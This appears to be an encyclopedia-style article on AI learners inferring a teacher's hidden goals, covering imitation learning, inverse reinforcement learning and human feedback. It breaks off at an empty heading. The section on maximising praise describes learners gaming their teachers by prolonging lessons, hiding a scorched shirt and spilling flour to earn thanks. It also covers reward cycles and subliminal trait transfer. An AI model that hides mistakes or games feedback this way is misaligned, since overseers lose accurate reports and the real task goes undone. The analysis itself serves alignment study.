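# Learning from a teacher without an observable reward or approval signal

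## The problem: only the teacher knows the goal

Learning from a teacher without an observable reward is a problem in machine learning and robotics. A *learner*, usually an artificial agent such as a robot or a software assistant, has to do what a person wants. That person is the *teacher*, even if they don't mean to teach, as when someone tidies their flat while a robot watches. The learner can't observe how well it is doing, because success depends on what the teacher wants, and the learner has access only to what the teacher does and says, which may be careless or mistaken.

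In *A social learning formalism for learners*, Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) tried to define success for such a learner, whatever kind of evidence it learns from. They were reacting against the usual way of giving a machine a goal.

### When a score follows every action

The usual way is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes it as learning what to do so as to maximise a number. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it finds itself in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The stream of these numbers is the *reward signal*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run, and the agent does not need to know what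 the rewards are for.

One worked example, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. It gets 1 point for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The robot can learn by trial how much risk to take on a low battery. But before it started, its designers had decided what people in the office want, by making one rescue as bad as three cans are good and counting nothing else.

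The agents described in the *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's book can judge their progress from what they sense directly. A chess player knows whether he has won, and a gazelle calf knows when it has fallen over. Sutton and Barto also put forward a "reward hypothesis", on which everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some number the agent receives. They warn that this number has to reflect what the designer truly wants, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Households don't come with a clean reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that much of the progress in reinforcement learning has relied on such functions, for example game scores and wins.

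### A robot, some dust and a rug

Suppose a robot cleaning a flat can quickly sweep the dust under the rug, leaving the floor looking spotless. If the owner wants a clean flat, the robot has failed and hidden the failure. If guests are on their way and the owner wants the flat to *look* clean, the robot has done fine, perhaps better than if it had spent half an hour cleaning properly. Cederborg and Oudeyer return to this example several times. It is a good one because the robot may know where every grain of dust lies and still not know whether it has done what the owner wanted.

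A designer could write a reward function, but it would have to use variables the robot can measure. A function that subtracts a point for each visible speck gives full marks to a robot that hides the specks under the rug, while one that also counts the specks under the rug gives it poor marks. Either function would work technically, but by choosing one, the designer decides which kind of flat the owner wants without ever having met the owner. In *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, a survey of learners of this kind, Cederborg (2017) gives much the same reason for leaving the goal open at design time: one system may ship to many people with different preferences, and designers cannot foresee every task it will meet.

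Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore define a learner that has no sensor to report success and no function to compute success from its inputs. It also cannot simply maximize some other observable quantity, such as presses of a reward button or resemblance to the teacher's movements.

The last condition can hold whether or not the learner hears the teacher's opinions. The owner of the flat may never comment on the cleaning, so the robot has to work from what it sees of the owner's habits. Another owner may praise the robot every evening, but the learner still has the same problem, because praise is only evidence of what the owner wants. If the owner says "good robot" after seeing the floor but not the underside of the rug, the robot is no closer to answering the question about the rug.

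Chatbots supply a current version of the second situation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with systems that learn from what users do with an answer, for instance whether they copy it. That work treats the user's true preference as unobserved. A copy occurs only if the user likes the answer and also bothers to act, so that

$$Y = Y^* \times T,$$

where *Y* is 1 if the user copies, *Y\** is 1 if the user likes the answer, and *T* is 1 if the user is moved to give any feedback. On this model a copy proves that the user liked the answer. The absence of a copy proves very little, since the user may have disliked the answer or may have read it with pleasure and closed the window. A system that counted every uncopied answer as a bad one would be learning partly about its users' habits with the mouse.

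As an intermediate step, Cederborg and Oudeyer express this problem in the language of reinforcement learning. They replace the reward the agent would normally receive with a hidden quantity, *H*<sub>r</sub>. The agent's actions affect *H*<sub>r</sub>, which in turn affects things the agent can see, such as the owner's face. The agent should still maximize *H*<sub>r</sub>, but it can never observe it directly. It has only beliefs about how its actions affect *H*<sub>r</sub> and how *H*<sub>r</sub> affects the owner's face, and it can revise both. The partially observable Markov decision process is already a standard model for agents that cannot see the whole state of the world, but with a hidden reward the agent is also uncertain about how well it is doing.

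A *utility function* represents the goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. The *teacher's utility function*, written *u*\*, scores each action by how much the teacher would want it if fully informed. This condition matters because an owner who admires the clean floor may not know that the dirt is under the rug. With guests ten minutes away, *u*\* for sweeping dirt under the rug is high for one sort of owner and low for the other. It is easy to confuse *u*\* with a reward signal, since both assign numbers to actions, but a learner receives a reward signal and never observes *u*\*.

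### Wanting something from the teacher

Many learners watch people for their own purposes. An animal may imitate a human because the human rewards it with food. A robot may watch demonstrations to widen the range of effects it can produce, or to learn facts about how the world works. Cederborg defines the field to exclude such learners, whose aim is to get something from the teacher.

The boundary affects how an imitator decides whom to imitate and when. The animal can imitate whoever gives the most food, and do so when imitation brings in more food than anything else would. The robot with a list of effects to achieve can likewise count how many it has mastered. A learner whose goal comes from the teacher has no comparable measure to guide these decisions.

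A learner that seeks reward and one that tries to do what the teacher wants can still face nearly the same problem. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention Alex, a parrot who learned a large number of fairly complex tasks from human trainers. Alex was a reward-seeker who worked for food, but to get it he had to work out what people wanted from him. His mind was so unlike theirs that he couldn't do this by asking himself what he would have meant by the same behaviour. The two kinds of learner behave alike as long as pleasing the teacher is the best way to get the reward, but they behave differently when hiding a mistake earns more reward than admitting it.

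### What counts as evidence

An *information source* is anything observable that bears on what the teacher wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer include demonstrations, spoken comments, pointing, eye gaze, facial expressions, button presses and EEG readings (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds some that people reveal unintentionally. For example, people reveal something about their preferences when they shove a robot aside or line up the shoes by the front door, even if the robot arrives after the shoes are in place. A reward function that a designer wrote by hand is also an information source, because it is imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted.

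The standard tool for learning from evidence of this kind is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \; P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{behaviour})}$$

On the right, *P*(goal) is the probability the learner gave the goal before seeing the behaviour, and *P*(behaviour | goal) is the probability of the observed behaviour if that were the goal. The denominator is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between two goals, and that an owner who wants a clean flat checks under the rug on 40% of evenings, while an owner who cares about looks does so on 10%. One check then raises the probability that the owner wants a clean flat to 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8.

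The calculation is easy, but it depends on the 40% and 10% figures, which are claims about how people with different goals behave. The robot can't observe these figures directly, just as it can't observe the owner's goal. If the two figures were swapped, the same glance under the rug would be evidence that the owner cares about appearances.

### Every algorithm contains an interpretation

Bayes' rule makes the learner's assumptions about people explicit, because somebody has to supply the probabilities. Cederborg argues that any algorithm that learns a policy by interacting with a teacher relies on some interpretation of the teacher's behaviour, even if the programmer never wrote one down. Cederborg and Oudeyer rename such algorithms "interpretation hypotheses", because each is a guess about a person and could be wrong.

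*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions a teacher demonstrates. It assumes that the teacher wants the learner to do what the teacher did, apart from some error. One common version treats the error as random noise around a flawless performance. These assumptions may suit a dance lesson, where the goal is to reproduce the movements, but they suit other lessons less well.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The learner can then pursue that reward by its own means, possibly better than the teacher did. This approach assumes that the teacher acted more or less optimally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails because people are still learning. Their example is a viewer who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender that treated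 each early choice as a considered one would infer that the viewer liked genres they were actually ruling out.

An algorithm that maximises the total of a teacher's button presses also relies on a guess about the teacher's goal. According to Cederborg and Oudeyer, that guess is correct only if the teacher is fully informed, scores absolute performance (not, say, improvement since the last attempt), and never stops pressing. With such a teacher, the total is the goal and ordinary reinforcement learning is the right tool, but few real teachers meet these conditions.

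Jeon and colleagues show what an interpretation looks like when researchers write it out in full. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and match every option to a course of action by the robot. Take a person who hits the off switch. The options were to press it or to leave it alone. Pressing it matches a robot that stops where it is, and leaving it alone matches whatever the robot was about to do. The probability of each choice then grows exponentially with the reward of the matching course of action:

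$$P(\text{choice} \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, r(\text{matching course of action})\big)$$

Here *r* is a candidate for the reward function the person has in mind, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, so the press is uninformative. At a very high β, a single press almost rules out every reward function under which carrying on would have been better. The paper also notes a weakness in that nobody observes the set of options, so the learner may be wrong about it. For example, an owner who doesn't know where the switch is could not have chosen to press it, so leaving the robot running doesn't show that they are content.

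*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without writing down a model of human behaviour. It trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward is known. In simulated robot-arm tasks this worked even with very poor demonstrations, up to the limit of what those demonstrations could reveal. But the network learns how to interpret behaviour from its training examples, so the method's guarantee holds only if the people it is later used with behave like the people in those examples. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a method of this kind must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data.

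None of these guesses will be exactly right about a human being, and Cederborg doesn't require them to be. Some are less wrong than others, and we can compare them because the machine has a fixed purpose, which is to do what the teacher wants. If the designer only wanted a machine that collects button presses, then a machine that collected them by any trick available would not be making a mistake.

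Suppose the robot in the flat once saw the owner nudge some crumbs under the rug with a foot. If it learns by imitation, it will conclude that dust goes under the rug. If it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the teacher is near-optimal, it will favour reward functions that barely penalise hidden crumbs. Both conclusions depend on what the programmers assumed about people. The owner may have been content with a floor that looked clean, or may have heard the doorbell and meant to deal with the crumbs later.

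## Why the learner should not simply copy the teacher

A robot that sees its owner nudge crumbs under the rug, and then does the same, relies on the assumption that what the teacher does is what the teacher wants it to do. This is about the simplest way to interpret a person, and it is attractive because nobody has to write a reward function. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that for a task such as grasping an object, showing what you want is easy, while designing a reward for it can be hard.

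The most common form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict a person's action from the situation they were in. When acting on its own, the robot does what it predicts the person would do. Cederborg includes "imitate the teacher's actions" in a short list of interpretations and warns that they may sound reasonable without being so. Whether imitation is a good interpretation depends on why the teacher acted as they did.

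### Actions that were not meant for the learner

Cederborg imagines a teacher who eats sweets in front of the television but probably doesn't want a robot learner to do the same. Copying the effects of the behaviour would be no better, since one predictable effect is bad teeth, and a robot that finds a more efficient way to damage teeth has misunderstood what the teacher wants. More data wouldn't fix this. The robot could learn exactly when the teacher watches television and which kind of tooth damage the teacher seems to prefer, and be no closer to knowing what to do. Treating the teacher as a near-perfect performer who makes random slips doesn't help either, because the teacher ate the sweets on purpose.

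Some of the teacher's actions serve wishes that are reasonable but concern only the teacher. Someone who goes to the kitchen and makes coffee wants coffee. They may be delighted if the robot brings them a cup, but they have no use for a robot that wants coffee itself. "The teacher should have coffee" and "whoever is acting should have coffee" both explain the trip to the kitchen. A later section discusses the general problem that many goals can fit the same behaviour.

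Some of a teacher's actions make up for a weakness that the learner does not share. An office worker might keep a password on a sticky note because they would otherwise forget it. A software assistant that never forgets a password would gain nothing from the note and would still take on the security risk. The worker may have chosen well, given their memory, so looking for mistakes in the demonstration may not show that the assistant should act differently.

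The learner may also be unable to copy the teacher because their bodies differ. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, since a recording of a human arm doesn't determine what a robot with different joints should do. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury et al., 2025) describes three such cases. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks a person's sense of touch. Even when a person gives demonstrations by remotely controlling a robot, another robot of the same make and model may not be able to follow them exactly, because parts vary and wear out.

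In these cases, neither more demonstrations nor more computing power removes the error. The learner will make some mistakes, so it needs to know which ones are serious, and a teacher who never makes them can't demonstrate that. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore have the learner practise. It looks for a policy that does well compared with the teacher under every reward function in a given class. It starts some of its practice from situations it can reach, taken from other data such as clumsier robot attempts. On simulated movement tasks, this worked better than practising only from the teacher's situations.

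### A definition of success that rewards missing

Suppose a teacher throws a basketball at a hoop and usually misses. An observer could easily guess what the teacher is trying to do, especially if the teacher groans after each miss. A learner with the same body, standing in the same place, should throw the ball through the hoop if it can.

A classical formalism for imitation, which Cederborg discusses, implies the opposite. It describes the learner and its surroundings over time by a series of states, does the same for the demonstrator, and measures how far apart the two are with a distance

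$$d : Z \times Z \to \mathbb{R},$$

where *Z* contains the states of both. Success means making *d* small, and zero is perfect imitation. Take a demonstration in which the ball bounces off the rim. A learner that reproduces it exactly gets *d* = 0. A learner that scores has done something different, so it gets a larger *d* on any measure that registers where the ball went. The optimal action is to miss on purpose, and having the same body as the teacher only makes a perfect miss easier to achieve.

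Measuring the distance between the learner's throw and the throw the teacher intended would not fix the definition. Whoever picks that distance must already know what the teacher intended, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. The formalism also cannot use the groan, because it takes only demonstrations as input.

Another formalism in Cederborg's survey treats demonstrations as the output of a function from situations to actions, which the learner must approximate. Its proponents suggest discarding bad demonstrations or smoothing them over. This may well improve the learner's performance, but by the formalism's own definition it makes the approximation worse. Sometimes there are also no good demonstrations to keep. For example, if the task is to throw a ball as far as possible and the robot's arm is much stronger than the teacher's, every demonstrated throw will be shorter than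 what the robot could achieve.

The best-known learner to outdo its teacher is the model helicopter in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre from an expert pilot and kept roughly the best five. They assumed that the pilot had one ideal path in mind and that each flight was a noisy version of it, flown at its own uneven pace. Their algorithm alternated between aligning the flights in time and estimating the ideal path, while respecting the physics of the helicopter. Averaging the flights without aligning them would have mixed up different moments of the manoeuvre and produced a path that no helicopter could fly. They also gave the algorithm the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as that a good flip stays in one place.

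If success meant staying close to the pilot's actual flights, all of the helicopter's improvements would count as errors. The loops in the inferred path were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, and the helicopter usually followed that path more consistently than he had flown. He agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The researchers had repeatedly failed to write a workable path by hand for the "tic-toc", a manoeuvre in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the helicopter flew the inferred path at the first attempt.

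The method still interprets the teacher's behavior, by assuming that the teacher is aiming at a single path and misses it at random. This assumption describes a stunt pilot well. But a learner that applied it to five recordings of the teacher with the sweets would treat an evening of sweets and television as the teacher's ideal.

### How small errors grow

Even when a learner should copy the teacher, it may do so imperfectly, and its errors can add up in tasks with many steps. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem. A cloned policy learns from situations that the teacher got into, but once it acts for itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. For example, a good driver stays in the lane and so never demonstrates how to get back from the verge. A clone that drifts a little to the right ends up in a situation its training didn't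 cover, where it is likely to make another mistake.

Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the teacher, measured in situations the teacher visits. Let the task last *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and write *J* for the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

The square is there because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. Suppose a robot errs once in a thousand steps, and every step from its first error onwards is wrong. On a task of 100 steps, it can expect about 4.9 wrong steps, within the bound of 10. If each error spoiled only one step, it could expect 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected number from 4.9 to about 18.8, almost four times as many.

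Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, the teacher labels the situations the learner reached with the actions the teacher would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss then grows like *u*ε*T*, where ε is now measured on situations the learner visits and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The growth is linear when *u* is small, as on a road with a wide verge, but on a cliff road *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. The method also needs a teacher who is willing to keep labelling.

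For some years the usual reading was that cloning from recordings alone suffers quadratic growth and that asking the teacher cures it. Foster, Block and Misra showed that this is too pessimistic. Let *p* be the probability that learner and teacher choose differently at least once during the task. Up to the first difference both are in the same situations, so *p* comes out the same whether we follow the teacher's run or the learner's. If *R* is the largest total reward available, the learner loses at most *R* × *p*. It remains to keep *p* small, and training with the *logarithmic loss* does this. That loss penalises a policy by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the teacher's action, so ruling out something the teacher then does is very expensive. For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 −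 δ, no more than

$$8R \, \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner is choosing among. The length of the task doesn't appear except through *R*. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows linearly. If the whole task is worth one point, it needn't grow at all.

This also applies to the robot that errs once in a thousand steps. Its *p* is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18% over 200, because it has the same independent chance of error at every step. A clone trained with the logarithmic loss need not get worse in that way. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's shortfall, relative to the reward available, stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer.

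The result holds only if the teacher's policy is among those the learner can represent, which rules out the robot that can't reach the middle of a backflip. The learner must also use much the same rule throughout the task, because quadratic growth can return if it learns a separate rule for each step. When the teacher's choices are partly random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues accept that asking the teacher often helps in practice and suggest that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

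All these guarantees compare the learner with the teacher. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" can be any policy, not just an optimal one. If the teacher is a player who misses most shots, a perfect copy will also miss most shots, however long the game lasts.

### Copying someone who sees something else

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of a driver who slows down because of a speed limit sign. An imitator without access to the speed limit cannot imitate the driver. Missing information can also lead an imitator to false beliefs.

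Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give a very small example in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's behaviour, without being told about the tip-off, learns two things: the expert opens each box half the time, and whatever box the expert opens contains the prize. Both are true. Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and updates on that choice as though the expert had made it:

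$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 1.$$

Whichever box the model picks, it then assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, when the correct probability is one half. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so it is not evidence of the prize's location.

The solution is to treat the learner's own action as an intervention, written do(open 1), which removes the link from the prize's location to the choice. Then *P*(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) is still ½, and the learner updates its belief only when it sees what is in the box. In longer tasks, a learner that reasons this way can experiment and, under broad conditions, come to behave like the expert. But the designer must know which hidden facts the expert was acting on. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing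 cheeseburgers although the customer has said that the menu is tacos. Such a chatbot can take its own guess about the menu as evidence of what the menu contains.

Extra information can also do harm. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a driver. The camera images show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well, the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

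De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers that compared two policies trained to imitate driving in the video game GTA V, only one of which saw the car's recent path. That policy was better at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, but it covered a distance of only 145, against 269 for the other, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied considerably between runs, but De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. When they displayed the player's previous move on the screen in the game Pong, the imitating policy predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. In both games, choosing a policy only by how well it predicted the teacher would have meant choosing the one that performed worse.

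Their proposed solution trains a policy that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then searches for the right subset, either by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagree or by trying the candidates out and measuring the reward. A learner without a reward signal can only ask the expert. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the problem remains a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance carries over to another. Its examples include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions.

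### What infants copy

Infants learn a lot from watching adults, and there is some evidence that they don't just copy movements. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten, with five toys built for the study, so no child could have played with them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull, and another was a box with a buzzer that an adult could sound with a stick.

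One group watched an adult do the intended act with each toy three times. A second group saw him try and fail three times. For example, his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick missed the button, first to the left, then to the right, then too high. He said nothing about failing and kept a neutral face. Two control groups saw neither the act nor the attempt. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. The children who had seen only failures performed the acts the adult had been attempting, so they would have been poor imitators on the distance measure. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements as the adult's hand, but this did not lead children to produce the acts. The path of the movement was apparently not enough to suggest a goal.

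*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) describes an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For 14 of them, her hands were occupied holding a blanket around herself. For the other 13, her hands were free. A week later the infants got the lamp. According to Science News' *Infants emerge as picky imitators*, 69% of the hands-free group used their own foreheads, compared with only three infants in the other group. A conference version, *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, concludes that infants copy a new method only if it looks like the most sensible one available to the adult. The blanket gave the woman an obvious reason to use her head, but when her hands were free, the infants may have inferred that using the head mattered.

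This second result is less certain. A later replication, described in a Max-Planck-Gesellschaft press release, attributed the difference to a probable distraction during the experiment. Infants who were busy looking at the blanket may have taken in less of what the woman did with her head. This objection doesn't apply to Meltzoff's study, which had no blanket. Still, 69% of the infants who had watched a woman with free hands used their foreheads to light the lamp, though using a hand would have taken less effort, so we shouldn't conclude that infants attend only to the goal. Psychologists call the copying of needless steps over-imitation, and older children often do it too.

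### Copying in language models

Foster and colleagues note that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss is also the basis of language modelling. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text that somebody wrote, then writes by producing likely next pieces. Problems like those with the sweets and sticky notes arise here too. A model trained on customer service transcripts might promise to check with a colleague, because human agents often do, although it has no colleague to ask.

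Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model sometimes answered "cat", an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the experiment. The literature calls the first model the teacher because it produces the training data, though no one is trying to satisfy its preferences. The result suggests that an imitator can pick up traits that no one reviewing the demonstrations would have noticed.

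Nief and colleagues found the effect much more fragile than this suggests. They worked with small open models and trained them with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of middling size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a model trained on numbers from a model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard opening instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Cloud and colleagues had also reported the effect in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. For now, the effect seems to be a real risk of copying under some training set-ups but only weak evidence about copying in general.

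### When copying is right

Imitation is still a good method when the movements themselves matter. A dance pupil who finds a quicker route to the final pose has not improved on the teacher, and leaving out a step of a ritual because it has no visible effect would defeat the purpose. In such cases, a suitable measure of distance from the demonstration also measures success. The infants who bent down to the lamp may have thought the woman was showing them a game, and if she was, they were right to copy her movement.

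Copying also makes sense when a competent teacher does the same job the learner will do, with the same abilities, information and aim. A skilled driver taking a passenger across town is a good model for an automated car that detects everything the driver notices. But any of these conditions can fail without the recordings showing it. A teacher who knows the robot is watching may also slow down or exaggerate to be understood, as a later section discusses.

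Cederborg mentions a classification of imitation tasks by what the demonstrator wants reproduced, such as the exact movement or the final position of an object. A waiter who folds napkins into swans presumably wants a robot learning from him to copy the folds. If he wipes the tables in small circles, he probably just wants clean tables, so the robot could wipe in straight lines instead.

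## Why the learner should not maximise praise

The waiter could also watch the robot wipe a table and say "good" or "bad". Feedback can help where demonstrations can't, because people can judge a throw that they could never make themselves. A robot built to collect as much praise and as little criticism as it can acts on the hypothesis that more praise from its teacher means more success. Cederborg examines this hypothesis by asking what a resourceful learner would do if it took the hypothesis literally.

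### Clever ways to earn praise

Suppose a teacher praises more often than they scold, and stops commenting once the learner seems to have got the idea. A learner that maximises praise then does best by remaining a beginner for as long as the teacher is willing to continue. For example, a robot learning to fold shirts might hear "good" after six attempts in ten and "bad" after the other four, a net gain of 2 points per ten attempts. If it learns the job in 30 attempts, it collects 6 points before the teacher stops commenting. If it drags the lessons out to 300 attempts, it collects 60.

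If the teacher instead scolds more than they praise, the robot loses points in every lesson and loses none when there are no lessons. It therefore scores higher by making the lessons so unpleasant that the teacher gives up.

A robot that maximises praise could hide a shirt it has scorched at the bottom of the pile. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that showing a teacher a possible mistake lowers the score the learner can expect but makes that score more accurate. The added accuracy is of no use to a learner that maximises praise, but a learner trying to find out what the teacher wants may well accept a lower score to get it. A robot that maximises praise could also spill flour when left alone in the kitchen so that it would be thanked for sweeping it up.

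The robot needs no ill will to adopt these strategies, since they all follow from maximising praise. But whoever built it to fold shirts and keep the kitchen clean would consider every one of them a failure, so the hypothesis must have been wrong about what the teacher wants.

### When praise is the right target

The three conditions mentioned earlier, under which total praise is the right goal, rule out all of these strategies. An informed teacher has seen the scorched shirt and knows who spilled the flour. A teacher who scores absolute performance gives nothing extra for a recovery, so a kitchen that is clean again scores no better than one that stayed clean, and it scores worse while the flour is on the floor. A teacher who never stops scoring can't be driven away and keeps praising the learner after it becomes an expert, so learning slowly only delays the good scores.

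Doing the job is usually the best way to get praise, so Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a designer could combine a praise maximiser with a second system that detects when hiding something would get more praise and switches to other behaviour. This may be a sensible engineering compromise. But the second system has to predict what the teacher would think of something the teacher hasn't seen, which is a large part of the original problem.

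### What people do with a reward button

Real teachers don't use rewards only to judge what a learner has just done. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot through rewards and punishments. They found that people also used the reward channel to guide the robot, and that they changed how they used it as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. A reward meant as guidance is about something the robot has yet to do, but an ordinary reinforcement learner will credit it to whatever it has just done. People also gave more positive than negative feedback overall, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab page about the game used in this research.

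Some of the surplus praise was encouragement. People may reward a robot they know is doing badly in order to cheer it on. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) gave people a separate button for encouragement, people put less encouragement through the reward button and the robot learned better. It also cites earlier work in which people tended to stop rewarding an agent once it appeared to have learned its task. The teacher in the shirt-folding example, who praises generously and then falls silent, is therefore fairly realistic.

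### A dog that goes round in circles

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether a learner that tried to maximise people's feedback would learn the right thing. They recruited 39 people online to train cartoon dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A path led from the bottom left corner up two tiles, then right two tiles to a house. The other four tiles were garden, which the dogs were supposed to avoid. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

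Imagine a teacher who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. A dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down into the garden, down again, and left to the tile where it started. The last step earns praise because it takes the dog out of the garden. The lap adds up to

$$0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.$$

A lap of the garden earns the dog a full point in praise but brings it no nearer to the house. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. Suppose that entering the house earns a treat and ends the day, and that a day lasts at most ten steps. A dog that goes straight home collects three praises and a treat, worth 2.5 points in total. A dog that does a lap first collects 3.5. If days had no limit, a dog that valued later points almost as much as immediate ones would keep doing laps and never go home.

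If the teacher shocked the dog at both garden steps instead of scolding it, the dog's total reward for this lap would fall only to zero. The teacher can avoid such cycles in general by assigning each tile a value, highest at the house, and making the reward for each step equal to the change in value. The rewards around any loop then sum to zero. Cederborg sees little reason to expect people to give feedback this way, even when they care only about where the learner ends up.

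In the experiment, 36 of the 39 people gave net praise for exactly this lap, and the average total was 1.20. Ho and colleagues grouped the responses by similarity and found two large groups of 17 people each. One group did roughly what the imagined teacher does. The other praised almost any step onto the path, even a step away from the house, which rewards a dog for pacing up and down. Only one person's feedback looked designed for a learner that maximises reward.

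When asked whether a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing, 35 of the 39 people said it would, so most of them probably didn't think that dogs live in the moment and wouldn't plan a lap.

People may also correct their feedback when they teach one animal over a longer period. Another 37 people trained a single dog for eight days. The dog followed a script in which it improved steadily and then walked the lap on the last day. The lap still earned 0.67 on average, although only 24 of the 37 now gave it net praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, put seven perfect days before the lap. Its average value fell to 0.19, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. So people do wean a learner off rewards, but slowly, and they were still rewarding the correct steps at the end.

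In the most telling experiment in the 2019 paper, the dogs actually learned from their teachers. Each of 180 people trained one dog, controlled by one of six programs. Four of the programs maximised reward in different ways, and two treated feedback as evidence of which actions the teacher considered correct. All six kinds of dog learned to stay on the path. People could teach the whole task to the dogs that treated feedback as evidence, but the reward maximisers tended to stay outside the house and collect praise. All six programs could learn the task from a simulated teacher that mainly rewarded arriving at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. The human teachers had been told that a bonus depended on the dog's performance, yet they didn't cut the rewards that the dogs were exploiting, and they were slightly more generous to the reward maximisers that planned ahead.

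The teachers were paid a small sum to train cartoon dogs online. Professional animal trainers would presumably do better, but most people who teach household robots will also be amateurs.

### Feedback as a verdict on an action

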